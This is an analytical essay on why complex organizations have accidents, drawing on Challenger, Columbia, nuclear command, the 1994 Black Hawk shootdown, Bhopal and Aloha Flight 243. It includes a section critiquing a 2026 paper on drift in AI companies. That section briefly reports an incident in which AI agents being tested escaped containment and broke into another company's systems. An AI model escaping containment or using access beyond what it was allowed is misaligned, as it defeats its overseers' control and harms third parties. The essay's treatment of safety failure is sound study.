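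Engineers had expected the O-rings in the booster rockets to come back from flights undamaged, but in 1981 one came back damaged. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, analysed the damage, thought they had fixed the cause and decided it was safe to fly. The O-rings on the next flight came back undamaged. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and over the years they accepted increasing damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed.

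The pattern of the evidence made the danger hard to see. In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the two shuttle disasters, Vaughan explains that a flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some of the damage came from such unusual circumstances that the engineers did not expect it to recur. Later, damage became so common that it looked like a normal part of how the shuttle worked. Every part of the shuttle had anomalies, so O-ring damage did not stand out.

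Nobody hid the problem from senior managers. Before each launch, the engineers' conclusions went through four levels of review, and about 150 people attended the last one. Reviewers were supposed to challenge the analysis, but they depended on the project engineers for information. The engineers fixed any weaknesses they found before passing the analysis up, so the case for flying looked stronger at each level. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy: the way an organization is divided up keeps the people in charge from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything.

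### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was below freezing, much colder than at any previous launch. Engineers at Thiokol in Utah were worried about the O-rings, so they began a telephone conference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida at 8:15 the evening before. Thirty-four people took part. They chose the time so that they could decide before workers began fuelling the shuttle at 12:30 a.m., because draining the tank would be expensive.

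The engineers had divided up the charts to save time, and some wrote the final recommendation without having seen the data. The recommendation was not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which also had the most O-ring damage. But some of the engineers' charts contradicted that limit. NASA managers in Alabama were angry. They would have to defend the recommendation to their superiors with flawed data, and a permanent 53-degree limit would delay many other launches.

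Thiokol then asked for a break and left the line. Four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. They had no new data, but they told NASA that they had re-examined the evidence and now favoured a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything more to say, and nobody spoke.

People at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people there agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

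### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

Vaughan studied the engineering documents and more than 9,000 pages of interviews in the National Archives, and rejected the usual explanation in the press, that NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to the schedule. That explanation treats the managers as what scholars call "amoral calculators", people who consciously weigh what they would gain by breaking a safety rule against what they would lose.

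The managers had reason to believe that the design was safe, because every official analysis until that night had classed the O-rings as an acceptable risk, and tests had supported NASA's trust in the backup rings. They probably also cared about more than the schedule, since NASA had stopped flights when it recognized a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, and the managers in Alabama had forwarded earlier recommendations not to launch.

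The presidential commission that investigated the accident was much harder on the managers. It found that they had kept problems from higher levels and taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". It also blamed poor testing and a failure to study the record of earlier flights. Vaughan replies that the commission treated faults of the organization as faults of individuals and overlooked how Congress and the White House had contributed by underfunding the shuttle.

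The commission's criticism is most convincing about the final night. The engineers had not accepted this risk, and Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. Four managers overruled the engineers without new evidence, a change that is hard to describe as gradual.

In Vaughan's own account, the schedule also determined when the conference began and how carefully the engineers prepared, and it made a temperature limit especially unwelcome. The archives are good evidence that nobody decided to gamble with the crew's lives, but an incentive can influence people who never make such a calculation. If delaying the launch had caused no problems, NASA would probably have waited for a warmer day.

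### What 24 successful flights proved

Challenger was the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 before it had all returned safely. According to the commission, this record strengthened the belief of NASA's leaders that the shuttle was ready for routine service. In fact it was weak evidence. If each flight has the same chance *p* of disaster and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴:

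| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 successes |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 79 percent |
| 4 percent | 38 percent |
| 12 percent | 5 percent |

At 95 percent confidence, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce 24 straight successes less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 11.7 percent, so the shuttle's record was compatible with a loss on almost one flight in eight. NASA would have needed 299 successful flights in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent.

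A successful flight is some evidence of safety. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of losing the next shuttle at 1 in 26 after 24 successful flights. That is still a frightening risk for a vehicle that NASA had declared operational after four flights.

Even these calculations are too generous to NASA, because they assume that the 25th flight was like the others. No shuttle had ever launched in such cold weather, so the earlier flights revealed little about how the O-rings would behave at that temperature. Several of those flights had also come back with damaged O-rings, and counting them simply as successes ignores that damage, which was the most useful information they provided.

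### Lessons that did not last

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had struck earlier shuttles too, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for satellite photographs of the damage, but a manager refused, partly because getting them would delay the next launch. The investigators concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the Challenger disaster.

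NASA had made many changes. The presidential commission had called for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and local safety staff still got their funds from the programmes they were checking. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers. Vaughan points out that any accidents the other changes prevented are invisible in hindsight.

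The Columbia investigators adopted much of Vaughan's theory, but this is not independent confirmation, because she worked on their staff and helped write their report. She writes that NASA then advertised, in December 2003, for a contractor to change its culture, including its obsession with deadlines, but wanted proposals within three weeks and the first results within six months.

Vaughan later compared NASA with air traffic control, which had also been short of money but had avoided such disasters. In 2004 a new radar centre near Boston moved controllers from small, dark rooms into a large, bright one where they struggled to hear one another. Managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room together. Vaughan credits the controllers' legal right to a say in new technology and their habit of arguing openly. But part of the difference may come from the feedback rather than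 the organizations, because controllers find out within hours that they cannot hear a colleague, whereas a weak O-ring may survive 24 flights.

### The companies building AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. It draws four mechanisms from earlier research: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. It finds these in the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and in the leading AI companies. The companies are racing one another, and they treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety teams are separate from the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce their own safety policies.

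Production pressure is the easiest of these to accept. The argument about false assurance is also sound in principle, because a new model may differ from the last one as much as a freezing launch differs from a warm one. As evidence, the paper cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that a safeguard failed, but not that OpenAI had relied on past success.

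The main evidence for structural secrecy is the public statements of safety researchers who left. They know the companies well, but those who stayed may see things differently. Barkett and colleagues themselves say the industry has hardly had any oversight, so "erosion" of oversight is a poor description. A company can also drift away from a safety standard only if there was one.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Barkett and colleagues picked three organizations because investigators had documented their disasters thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry examined, including rail and health care. If nearly every organization has these mechanisms, finding them in AI companies reveals little about the danger.

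Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 organizations running a hazardous technology will have a catastrophe, and that all of those have the four mechanisms. If 80 percent of the safe organizations also have them, an organization with the mechanisms has about a 1.2 percent chance of catastrophe, barely above the 1 percent average. If only 10 percent of the safe ones have them, the chance is about 9 percent. Studies of disasters cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

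Barkett and colleagues propose a better test, tracking how AI companies revise their safety policies. Companies that are learning should revise them after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting should loosen them when a competitor gets ahead. The researchers concede that "consistency is not proof", and the evidence fits both explanations until someone runs this test.

### Missing knowledge, self-interest or neither

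Ambiguous feedback seems to be mostly a problem of missing knowledge. NASA did not know how a cold O-ring would behave, but could have found out with more testing. Blame and softened reports seem to come from self-interest, because the people responsible are protecting themselves or their organization.

The gradual acceptance of anomalies is harder to classify. Both knowledge and incentives were involved, because the engineers did not fully understand the damage and schedule pressure discouraged the analysis that might have corrected them. But they also made a mistake that people under no schedule pressure could make, which was to judge each new case by the last one they had accepted, so that no single step looked big enough to question.

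Structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it, is the best candidate for a cause of failure that is neither missing knowledge nor bad incentives. It cannot excuse the four Thiokol managers in the Challenger case, who knew that their engineers objected to the launch. But the engineers and their potential allies at NASA didn't know one another's views, even though they were on the same conference call, and most of them had nothing to gain from not knowing. Asking each person in turn for an opinion might have stopped the launch, without new research or a change in incentives.

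## The argument that structure is a separate cause

The confusion on the Thiokol conference call suggests that an organization's structure can do harm that neither missing research nor bad incentives fully explain. To conclude that structure is a separate root cause of catastrophe, one needs four premises:

1. Some accidents happen although everyone involved tried to be safe and knew what they could reasonably have known.
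2. The arrangement of parts and authority produced these accidents.
3. No other arrangement would remove the risk and still do the same job.
4. Such accidents can be catastrophic.

If careful, informed people still have accidents, ignorance and incentives cannot be the whole explanation. But bad luck might be, so the argument must also link the accidents to the system's structure. It must then rule out a safer structure. If one was possible, it probably went unused because nobody knew of it or because somebody gained by keeping the old one, which would bring the explanation back to ignorance or incentives.

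Perrow usually explained organizations by power, but Three Mile Island seemed different. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls deciding that "something other than power was at work here," which he identified as complexity and tight coupling. The remark carries some weight because he was inclined to look for power first, but it only records how the theory began.

Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list organizational risks separately from malicious use, the AI race and rogue AIs. But their category is wider than Perrow's, because it includes organizations that neglect safety research or suppress their employees' concerns. Ignorance or incentives could explain both failures, so listing organizational risks separately does not show that structure is a separate cause.

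### People who want the same thing

Economists use the theory of teams to study organizations whose members have no conflicts of interest. The standard work is Marschak and Radner (1972), *Economic theory of teams*. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. The theory covers who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules they should then follow.

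A small example shows how such a team can do badly. Two workers run a plant, and each sees only their own warning light. Each light is red half the time, independently of the other, and the plant is in danger only when both are red. Either worker can stop the plant. If they can talk, they will stop it exactly when both lights are red. If they can't, the rule that catches every danger with the fewest needless stops is for one designated worker to stop the plant whenever that worker's light is red. This still stops the plant needlessly a quarter of the time.

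Both workers are careful and want the same thing, so incentives don't explain the loss. It results from what each worker can see and whom each can talk to, and a telephone would prevent it. A critic could still call this ignorance, because each worker lacks a fact that the other has.

### The same people with different error rates

A model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985), partly avoids that difficulty because it changes the organization's structure while holding each person's knowledge and judgement fixed. The organization has to accept good projects and reject bad ones. Its members make mistakes, and they can tell one another only whether they think a project is good or bad. In a hierarchy, two people must approve a project, while in what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, either person can approve it alone.

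If each person independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

Nuclear forces face the same choice in what strategists call the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, point out that many measures make one demand easier to meet and the other harder.

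Suppose that an officer approves a false launch order 10 percent of the time and a genuine one 90 percent of the time. A second officer with the same error rates changes the results in one of two ways, depending on the rule:

| Rule | False orders carried out | Genuine orders carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 10% | 90% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 81% |
| Either is enough | 19% | 99% |

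The officers are equally careful and well informed under all three rules. Yet false orders get through 19 times as often when either officer can act alone as when both must agree.

Choosing between the rules for two officers means deciding what should happen when they disagree. With these numbers, they disagree on 18 percent of orders, whether the orders are genuine or false, so a disagreement is not evidence either way. The better rule depends on how common false orders are and how bad each mistake would be. If carrying out a false order is 1,000 times worse than failing to carry out a genuine one, both officers should have to agree before an order is carried out, unless genuine orders are more than 1,000 times as common as false ones.

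Sah and Stiglitz deliberately leave incentives out of their model. They argue that organizations can perform badly because people are fallible, even when nobody has bad intentions. This is good support for the claim that an organization's structure can itself produce errors, although it comes from a model rather than from real accidents.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) note in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organization's structure influences which errors individuals make as well as how those errors combine. Structure may also affect how competent those individuals are. In the 1985 paper, each member of a polyarchy chooses their own successor, while the head of a hierarchy chooses both successors. The hierarchy is then more likely to end up with two competent people, and also more likely to end up with two incompetent ones. An organization's structure may therefore be part of the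 reason it has incompetent managers, although structural explanations usually take people's competence as given.

### Could a better arrangement remove the risk?

The same model counts against the claim that no arrangement removes the risk. Suppose there are four officers in two pairs. Both members of a pair must agree, but either pair is enough to launch. False orders then get through about 2 percent of the time and genuine ones about 96 percent, which is better than a single officer on both counts. In general, with *m* groups of *n* officers, the chance of approval is

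*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ

Three groups of three officers would carry out about 0.3 percent of false orders and 98 percent of genuine ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers of this kind, an organization can sort good from bad perfectly as long as its members do better than chance, and the only obstacle is the cost of the added layers.

The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that no arrangement removes the risk at an acceptable cost and in the time available. Sah and Stiglitz left time out of their basic model, but they note that adding levels slows decisions, and a missile warning may allow only minutes. The officers also rely on the same warning system, so adding more officers helps only up to a point, as with alarms that share a power supply.

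American presidents faced this problem in practice, because a surprise attack might kill the president before anyone could order a response. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a specific decision from him, a practice known as pre-delegation. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority at times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could be limited to one country.

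Pre-delegation, like letting either officer decide, makes a launch more certain but also makes a wrongful one more likely. If each of seven commanders had a 1 percent chance of wrongly using the authority in a crisis, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 7 percent. Technical locks can't fully solve the problem, because a commander who may have to act after the president's death needs everything required to give a valid order, and could give one while the president was still alive. Feaver and Geers write that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone lower down.

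Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, adds that giving lower-level commanders this ability early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. The main alternative is a communications network that would survive any attack. Feaver and Geers think such a network would be prohibitively expensive, if it is possible at all, whereas pre-delegation costs almost nothing.

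So the weaker premise is plausible for nuclear command, but Perrow doesn't apply it to every complex system. He argues that engineers can often build an equally complex system from separate modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest. His example is the 19th-century American textile industry. The huge, integrated mills of New England were vulnerable to fires, floods and economic downturns. Around Philadelphia, an industry of the same size consisted of small independent firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby.

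The comparison is imperfect because New England made cheap cloth, while Philadelphia made better and more expensive cloth. But it suggests that the premise applies mainly to systems that can't be divided into modules. Perrow puts existing nuclear plants in that group, which is why he wanted them abandoned.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to be tracking them all. An Air Force official said investigators had found more than 130 mistakes.

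In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". Snook was an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour and had himself been a victim of friendly fire. He thinks everyone behaved as one would expect, and he explains the accident partly by what he calls practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly departs from written procedure.

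The arrangement of people and equipment contributed to the accident. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, a later study by Leveson, Allen and Storey, shows its faults most clearly. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other friendly aircraft entered, but the helicopters had an exemption, and nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters lacked the F-15s' new anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on a different frequency, which the operation's commander had understood to be a safety measure.

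Controllers on the AWACS did not usually hand helicopters over to the controller responsible for the no-fly zone, because helicopters rarely flew far into it. That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. When mountains hid them from radar, the symbol that identified them disappeared from the controllers' screens. Snook also blames a broken computer terminal that had separated two of the controllers. Leveson and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because controllers handled helicopters the same way when they sat side by side.

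F-16 fighter pilots received the helicopters' schedule because the head of their squadron had gone out of his way to get it, but F-15 pilots did not. The operation's commander flew F-16s, saw the schedule at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had it. A post that once linked the Army's helicopters with the Air Force's planners had disappeared in a reorganization after September 1991, and nothing had replaced it.

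The claim that everyone tried to be safe is harder to maintain. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the rules required F-15 pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who could have stopped them from shooting. The pilots did not do so. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew, and did not make a second pass to check. His wingman replied "tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. Two experienced staff were aboard the AWACS to help its new crew, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

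There had also been warnings. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become intense, and one thought it might explain why the F-15 pilots rushed to shoot. F-16s were due in the zone soon and might have got the credit for shooting down an enemy aircraft. The officials saw no need for haste, because the helicopters threatened nobody.

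Fighter pilots who are eager to shoot down an enemy can be careless even if, as Snook can reply, all of this was predictable. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled only one, who was acquitted, but ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. Careful pilots with nothing to gain would probably have made the required report and waited. Even that might not have prevented the shootdown, because the AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area and did not mention them when the F-15 pilots twice reported unidentified contacts.

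The shootdown is therefore a good example of a dangerous arrangement, though not of an accident that happened although everyone tried to be safe. If the F-15 pilots had received the schedule, they would probably have held their fire, even with the same rivalry and poor discipline. The arrangement was also easy to fix. Afterwards the military put the helicopters' flight times into the daily orders and installed new radios in the Black Hawks. These two changes closed gaps that had contributed to the deaths, although Perrow calls the hundreds of changes that followed largely irrelevant. The operation could still do its job after them, so a safer arrangement was possible.

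### How rare catastrophes are

TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* describes the shootdown as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. The Bhopal catastrophe was much larger. During the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of toxic gas leaked from the Union Carbide plant there. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) reports that at least 2,000 people died immediately. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (National Academies, 2012) gives a figure close to 3,800 and adds that many residents ran out of their homes straight into the gas.

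Perrow stresses how unusual this disaster was. Hundreds of chemical plants that could have caused a similar one had been running for decades. Such a disaster needs an unfavourable wind, many people nearby, no warning, houses that let the gas in, residents who do not know what the gas is, and an inadequate emergency response. If any one of these conditions is missing, most people may survive.

In other accidents, the number of deaths depended heavily on timing and warning. An explosion in 1974 devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few people were at work and many residents were out shopping. In 1963 a landslide into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people in the valley below, who had no warning. Only a few people died when the Teton Dam in Idaho failed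 in 1976, because they had a few hours' notice.

After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, according to Perrow. The other conditions did not come together in any of them. Smaller accidents are far more common. GAO's *Chemical Accident Safety* (1996) reports more than 40,000 chemical incidents in the United States in 1994 alone, although it warns that many of the reports were unverified and others were missing.

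None of the seventeen releases became another Bhopal, which is encouraging, but the risk could still be fairly high. The calculation used for the shuttle's 24 successful flights gives an upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, of nearly one such disaster in every six releases of this kind.

A larger problem for the argument is that Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he thinks better management would have prevented them. That leaves no clear example of a catastrophe that was also a normal accident. Such a catastrophe would require a rare combination of failures inside the plant and then a rare combination of conditions outside it.

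The premise is only that such accidents can be catastrophic, which is still plausible for some systems. Most of the lucky circumstances on Perrow's list are local, such as the wind or the day of the week. They limit the harm from an accident at a chemical plant, but they would do little to limit the harm from a large nuclear launch, so nearly all the protection has to come before the launch.

### Somebody chose the structure

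Someone designs every reactor and every chain of command, so a critic can ask why the designer chose a dangerous arrangement. The reason could be ignorance, if the designer did not know about the danger, or an incentive, if the designer knew but wanted to save money. Structure would then only link the real cause to the accident. Perrow gives this objection some support. He writes that unexpected interactions seem to come from designs that emphasize efficiency and speed, and he blames the unsafe size of American reactors on power companies' wish to save money.

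But one can ask the same question about ignorance and incentives. The F-15 pilots did not know about the helicopters because the schedule never reached their squadron, and F-15 and F-16 pilots were rivals partly because of how the Air Force organized and rewarded them. Every cause has earlier causes, so tracing them back does not by itself favour one explanation over another. A more useful question is which change would also prevent similar accidents. A radio call about the two Black Hawks might have saved the 26 people aboard, but putting helicopter flights in the daily orders protected later flights. The missing schedule therefore fits the definition of a root cause better than the pilots' ignorance that day.

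Sometimes, too, nobody chose the structure. The Army and the Air Force developed their radios separately, a reorganization removed a post, and controllers seem to have skipped a step that usually made no difference. Nobody decided that fighter pilots should not know where the helicopters were. Leveson and colleagues use the term asynchronous evolution for cases like this, where one part of a system changes without matching changes in the others. This reply has limits, because commanders were responsible for noticing such gaps, and Leveson and colleagues fault them for not checking.

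The always/never dilemma is harder for the critic to attribute to ignorance or incentives. Even a designer who knows both officers' error rates exactly, has nothing personal to gain and can't add more officers or more time must choose between a system that carries out 1 percent of false orders and 81 percent of genuine ones, and a system that carries out 19 percent of false orders and 99 percent of genuine ones. The critic could count deterring an enemy as a gain, but then almost every useful activity, including giving oxygen to premature babies, would have an incentive explanation.

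The objection therefore succeeds when somebody rejected a safer arrangement to save money, or could easily have found one. It fails in two kinds of cases. In the first, the dangerous combination grew out of separate decisions that nobody could reasonably have been expected to compare. The Black Hawk case only partly fits this description, because the helicopter pilots had complained. In the second, even an informed and disinterested designer could only choose which kind of mistake to risk. Nuclear command fits this description well, as long as a country insists on being able to retaliate within minutes.

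## The objection that the cause is ignorance

By definition, a normal accident involves an interaction of failures that nobody anticipated. If somebody had anticipated it, engineers would have prevented the accident by moving a pipe, rewiring a warning light or rewriting an instruction. The accident therefore meets the test for an ignorance explanation. A critic can conclude that the real cause is ignorance, and that complexity is dangerous only because it keeps people from understanding a system.

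This objection arises from Perrow's definitions. Leveson and colleagues point out that under his definitions, normal accidents and component failure accidents differ only in whether people can anticipate them. A normal accident would then be an ordinary accident that people did not know enough to anticipate. It would not help Perrow to reply that nobody was to blame for failing to foresee it. Doctors in the 1940s were not to blame for failing to foresee that oxygen would blind premature babies, but their ignorance still caused the blindness.

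### Undiscovered, unshared and unconnected facts

People can be ignorant of a danger in at least three senses:

- Undiscovered facts: nobody knows, as with the effect of oxygen on premature babies' eyes.
- Unshared facts: somebody knows, but the person making the decision does not, as with the Babcock & Wilcox warning that never reached Three Mile Island.
- Unconnected facts: people know every relevant fact, but nobody has put the facts together, as with the legs and the software of the Mars Polar Lander.

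The capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 is another case in which nobody connected the relevant facts. Leveson and colleagues cite an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that different people had designed the ship, designed the harbour, managed the cargo and passengers, planned the timetable and run the vessel. Each decision could look correct to the person who made it, but none of these people knew how their decisions would interact with everyone else's.

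Ignorance does not explain every ignored warning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* describes the recall of millions of Firestone tyres as a case where nobody in an organization had enough information to see the whole situation. But it also discusses the failure of Barings Bank, where people noticed the signals but lacked the will or the authority to act on them.

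Research can find undiscovered facts, and better communication can spread unshared ones, although structural secrecy often gets in the way. Unconnected facts are harder to deal with, because someone first has to suspect that two familiar facts are related.

### Too many combinations to check

Failures can combine, as the valve failures did at Three Mile Island. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. An engineer who spent one minute on each combination and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about four years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 years for the triples.

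Even if each combination is extremely unlikely to cause an accident, the total risk can be high. Suppose that each triple independently has a one in a billion chance of causing an accident in a given year. The chance that at least one causes an accident is about 15 percent a year. If engineers then protect the plant against that triple, the risk is still about 15 percent because more than 166 million others remain.

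Now suppose the engineers divide the plant into ten sections of 100 parts each, so that a failure in one section cannot affect another. Only about 1.6 million triples can still interact, and the risk falls to about 0.16 percent a year. This is the best reply to the objection, because the new structure prevents most of the accidents even though nobody has learned which triples were dangerous.

In a real plant, engineers can quickly dismiss most combinations, and Michelson worked out the one that mattered at Three Mile Island without checking them all. Connecting the facts in advance is therefore hard, but not always impossible.

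### Turner's failures of foresight

Six years before *Normal Accidents*, the British sociologist Barry Turner published *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which treats disasters as failures of foresight. According to Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), Turner noticed that unheeded warnings had preceded the disasters he studied. If a disaster had warning signs, people could, at least in principle, have avoided it.

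*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, summarizes his account of how disasters develop. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions that fit them. During an "incubation period", which may last for years, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Something then triggers the disaster and exposes the problem. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs and precautions.

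Turner gave several reasons why the events go unnoticed. People may hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a smaller problem or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Some precautions are so out of date that nobody notices when people ignore them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

Most of these reasons concern unshared or unconnected facts, so Turner's work supports the objection. But he thought that organizations coordinate their work partly by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration", so organizing itself produces some shared blindness. Turner also doubted that random coincidences alone could produce a large disaster. He thought that a small error near the top of a hierarchy could, because the organization would use its resources to carry the error out efficiently. The structure then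 makes people's ignorance far more destructive.

The warnings Turner found were probably less obvious at the time. Perrow credits him with observing that accident inquiries turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones. An inquiry's report may list five missed signals, whereas the people involved saw those five among thousands of others.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that some accidents have no recognizable warnings because the best available knowledge is wrong. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away. The wind swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the aircraft to her death. Seat belts held the passengers in place, and the pilots landed the plane.

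Boeing had designed the aircraft to prevent this. Metal straps divided its skin into panels ten inches square. If the skin tore, the straps were supposed to redirect the crack so that a single panel flapped open and released the air safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew some early 737s had a manufacturing flaw that led to cracks, but they believed inspectors would find any crack long before it reached that length.

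On this aircraft, salt water had seeped between poorly bonded sheets of metal and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, so the straps could not contain it.

Boeing had tested the design thoroughly. Its engineers pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles they expected in the aircraft's working life, and no major cracks appeared. They also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine. The skin opened safely, as they had predicted. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, poorly bonded and exposed to salty air. The tests relied on the same assumptions as the design, so they could not show that the assumptions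 were wrong.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) argues more generally that any number of conditions might affect how a technology behaves, and a test can include only some of them. Engineers have to use their existing theories to decide which conditions matter, but those theories may be what the test needs to check.

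Downer also discusses a soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. Official American safety tests used sterile soil, but when researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil, the wheat in it died within two weeks. Scientists dispute how close this came to a disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that the government had formally approved field trials. The case counts somewhat against Downer's argument, because researchers found the danger through an ordinary experiment before anybody released the bacterium.

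Flight 243 is open to dispute too. The official investigators called the airline's maintenance "deficient", though Downer notes that few if any penalties followed. He says his argument does not depend on this case. If even the best-founded beliefs can be false, some accidents will result from false beliefs that nobody had good reason to doubt. The logic is sound, but it does not show how common such accidents are.

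### Epistemic and normal accidents compared

Downer compares the two types of accident on five points:

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee them? | No | No |
| Where are they more likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Are they likely to recur? | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| Do they overturn established knowledge? | Rarely | Yes |
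| Do they teach engineers much? | No | Yes |

Engineers cannot foresee a normal accident because there are too many possible combinations, and they cannot foresee an epistemic accident because they have no reason to doubt the belief that causes it.

The second point leads to different advice about new technology. Perrow thought that exotic new materials had made aircraft safer. Downer considers them a source of risk, because engineers have decades of experience with aluminium and little with its replacements. A panel of new material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, but it can still behave in ways engineers don't expect.

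An epistemic accident is likely to recur because every similar machine depends on the same false belief. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators could not find the cause. Another Comet broke up within four months. After the second accident, investigators recovered the wreckage and discovered that stress had built up at the corners of the square windows.

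The most important difference is in what people learn from the accident. Flight 243 changed what engineers believed about metal fatigue, and Downer reports that no similar accident has happened since. At Three Mile Island, investigators already knew that valves stick and that indicator lights can mislead, and only the combination was surprising. In Downer's view, people learn the same lesson from every normal accident, that trivial failures can combine into a disaster. If so, research after such accidents will do little to prevent the next one, which supports the view that their root cause is not ignorance.

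However, Three Mile Island is a poor example of an accident that does not recur. An earlier accident at Davis-Besse had begun in almost the same way, although Downer writes that the exact circumstances of Three Mile Island might never return even if the plant ran for 10,000 years. The industry also learned from Three Mile Island that operators could not trust the water level in the pressurizer. Either Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, as Hopkins argues, or normal accidents can recur and offer useful lessons.

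Another of Perrow's examples, the faulty cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, caused more than one accident. Downer reclassifies these accidents as component failures because they involved a single latch. He may be right, but if analysts reclassify every normal accident that recurs, the claim that normal accidents do not recur becomes true by definition.

### Rational accidents and the safety of jetliners

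If tests and models always leave something out, as Downer argues, airliners should be far less safe than they are. He takes up this puzzle in his later book, *Rational Accidents* (2023), where he renames epistemic accidents "rational accidents", partly because the false beliefs behind them are rational and partly because it is rational to expect such accidents.

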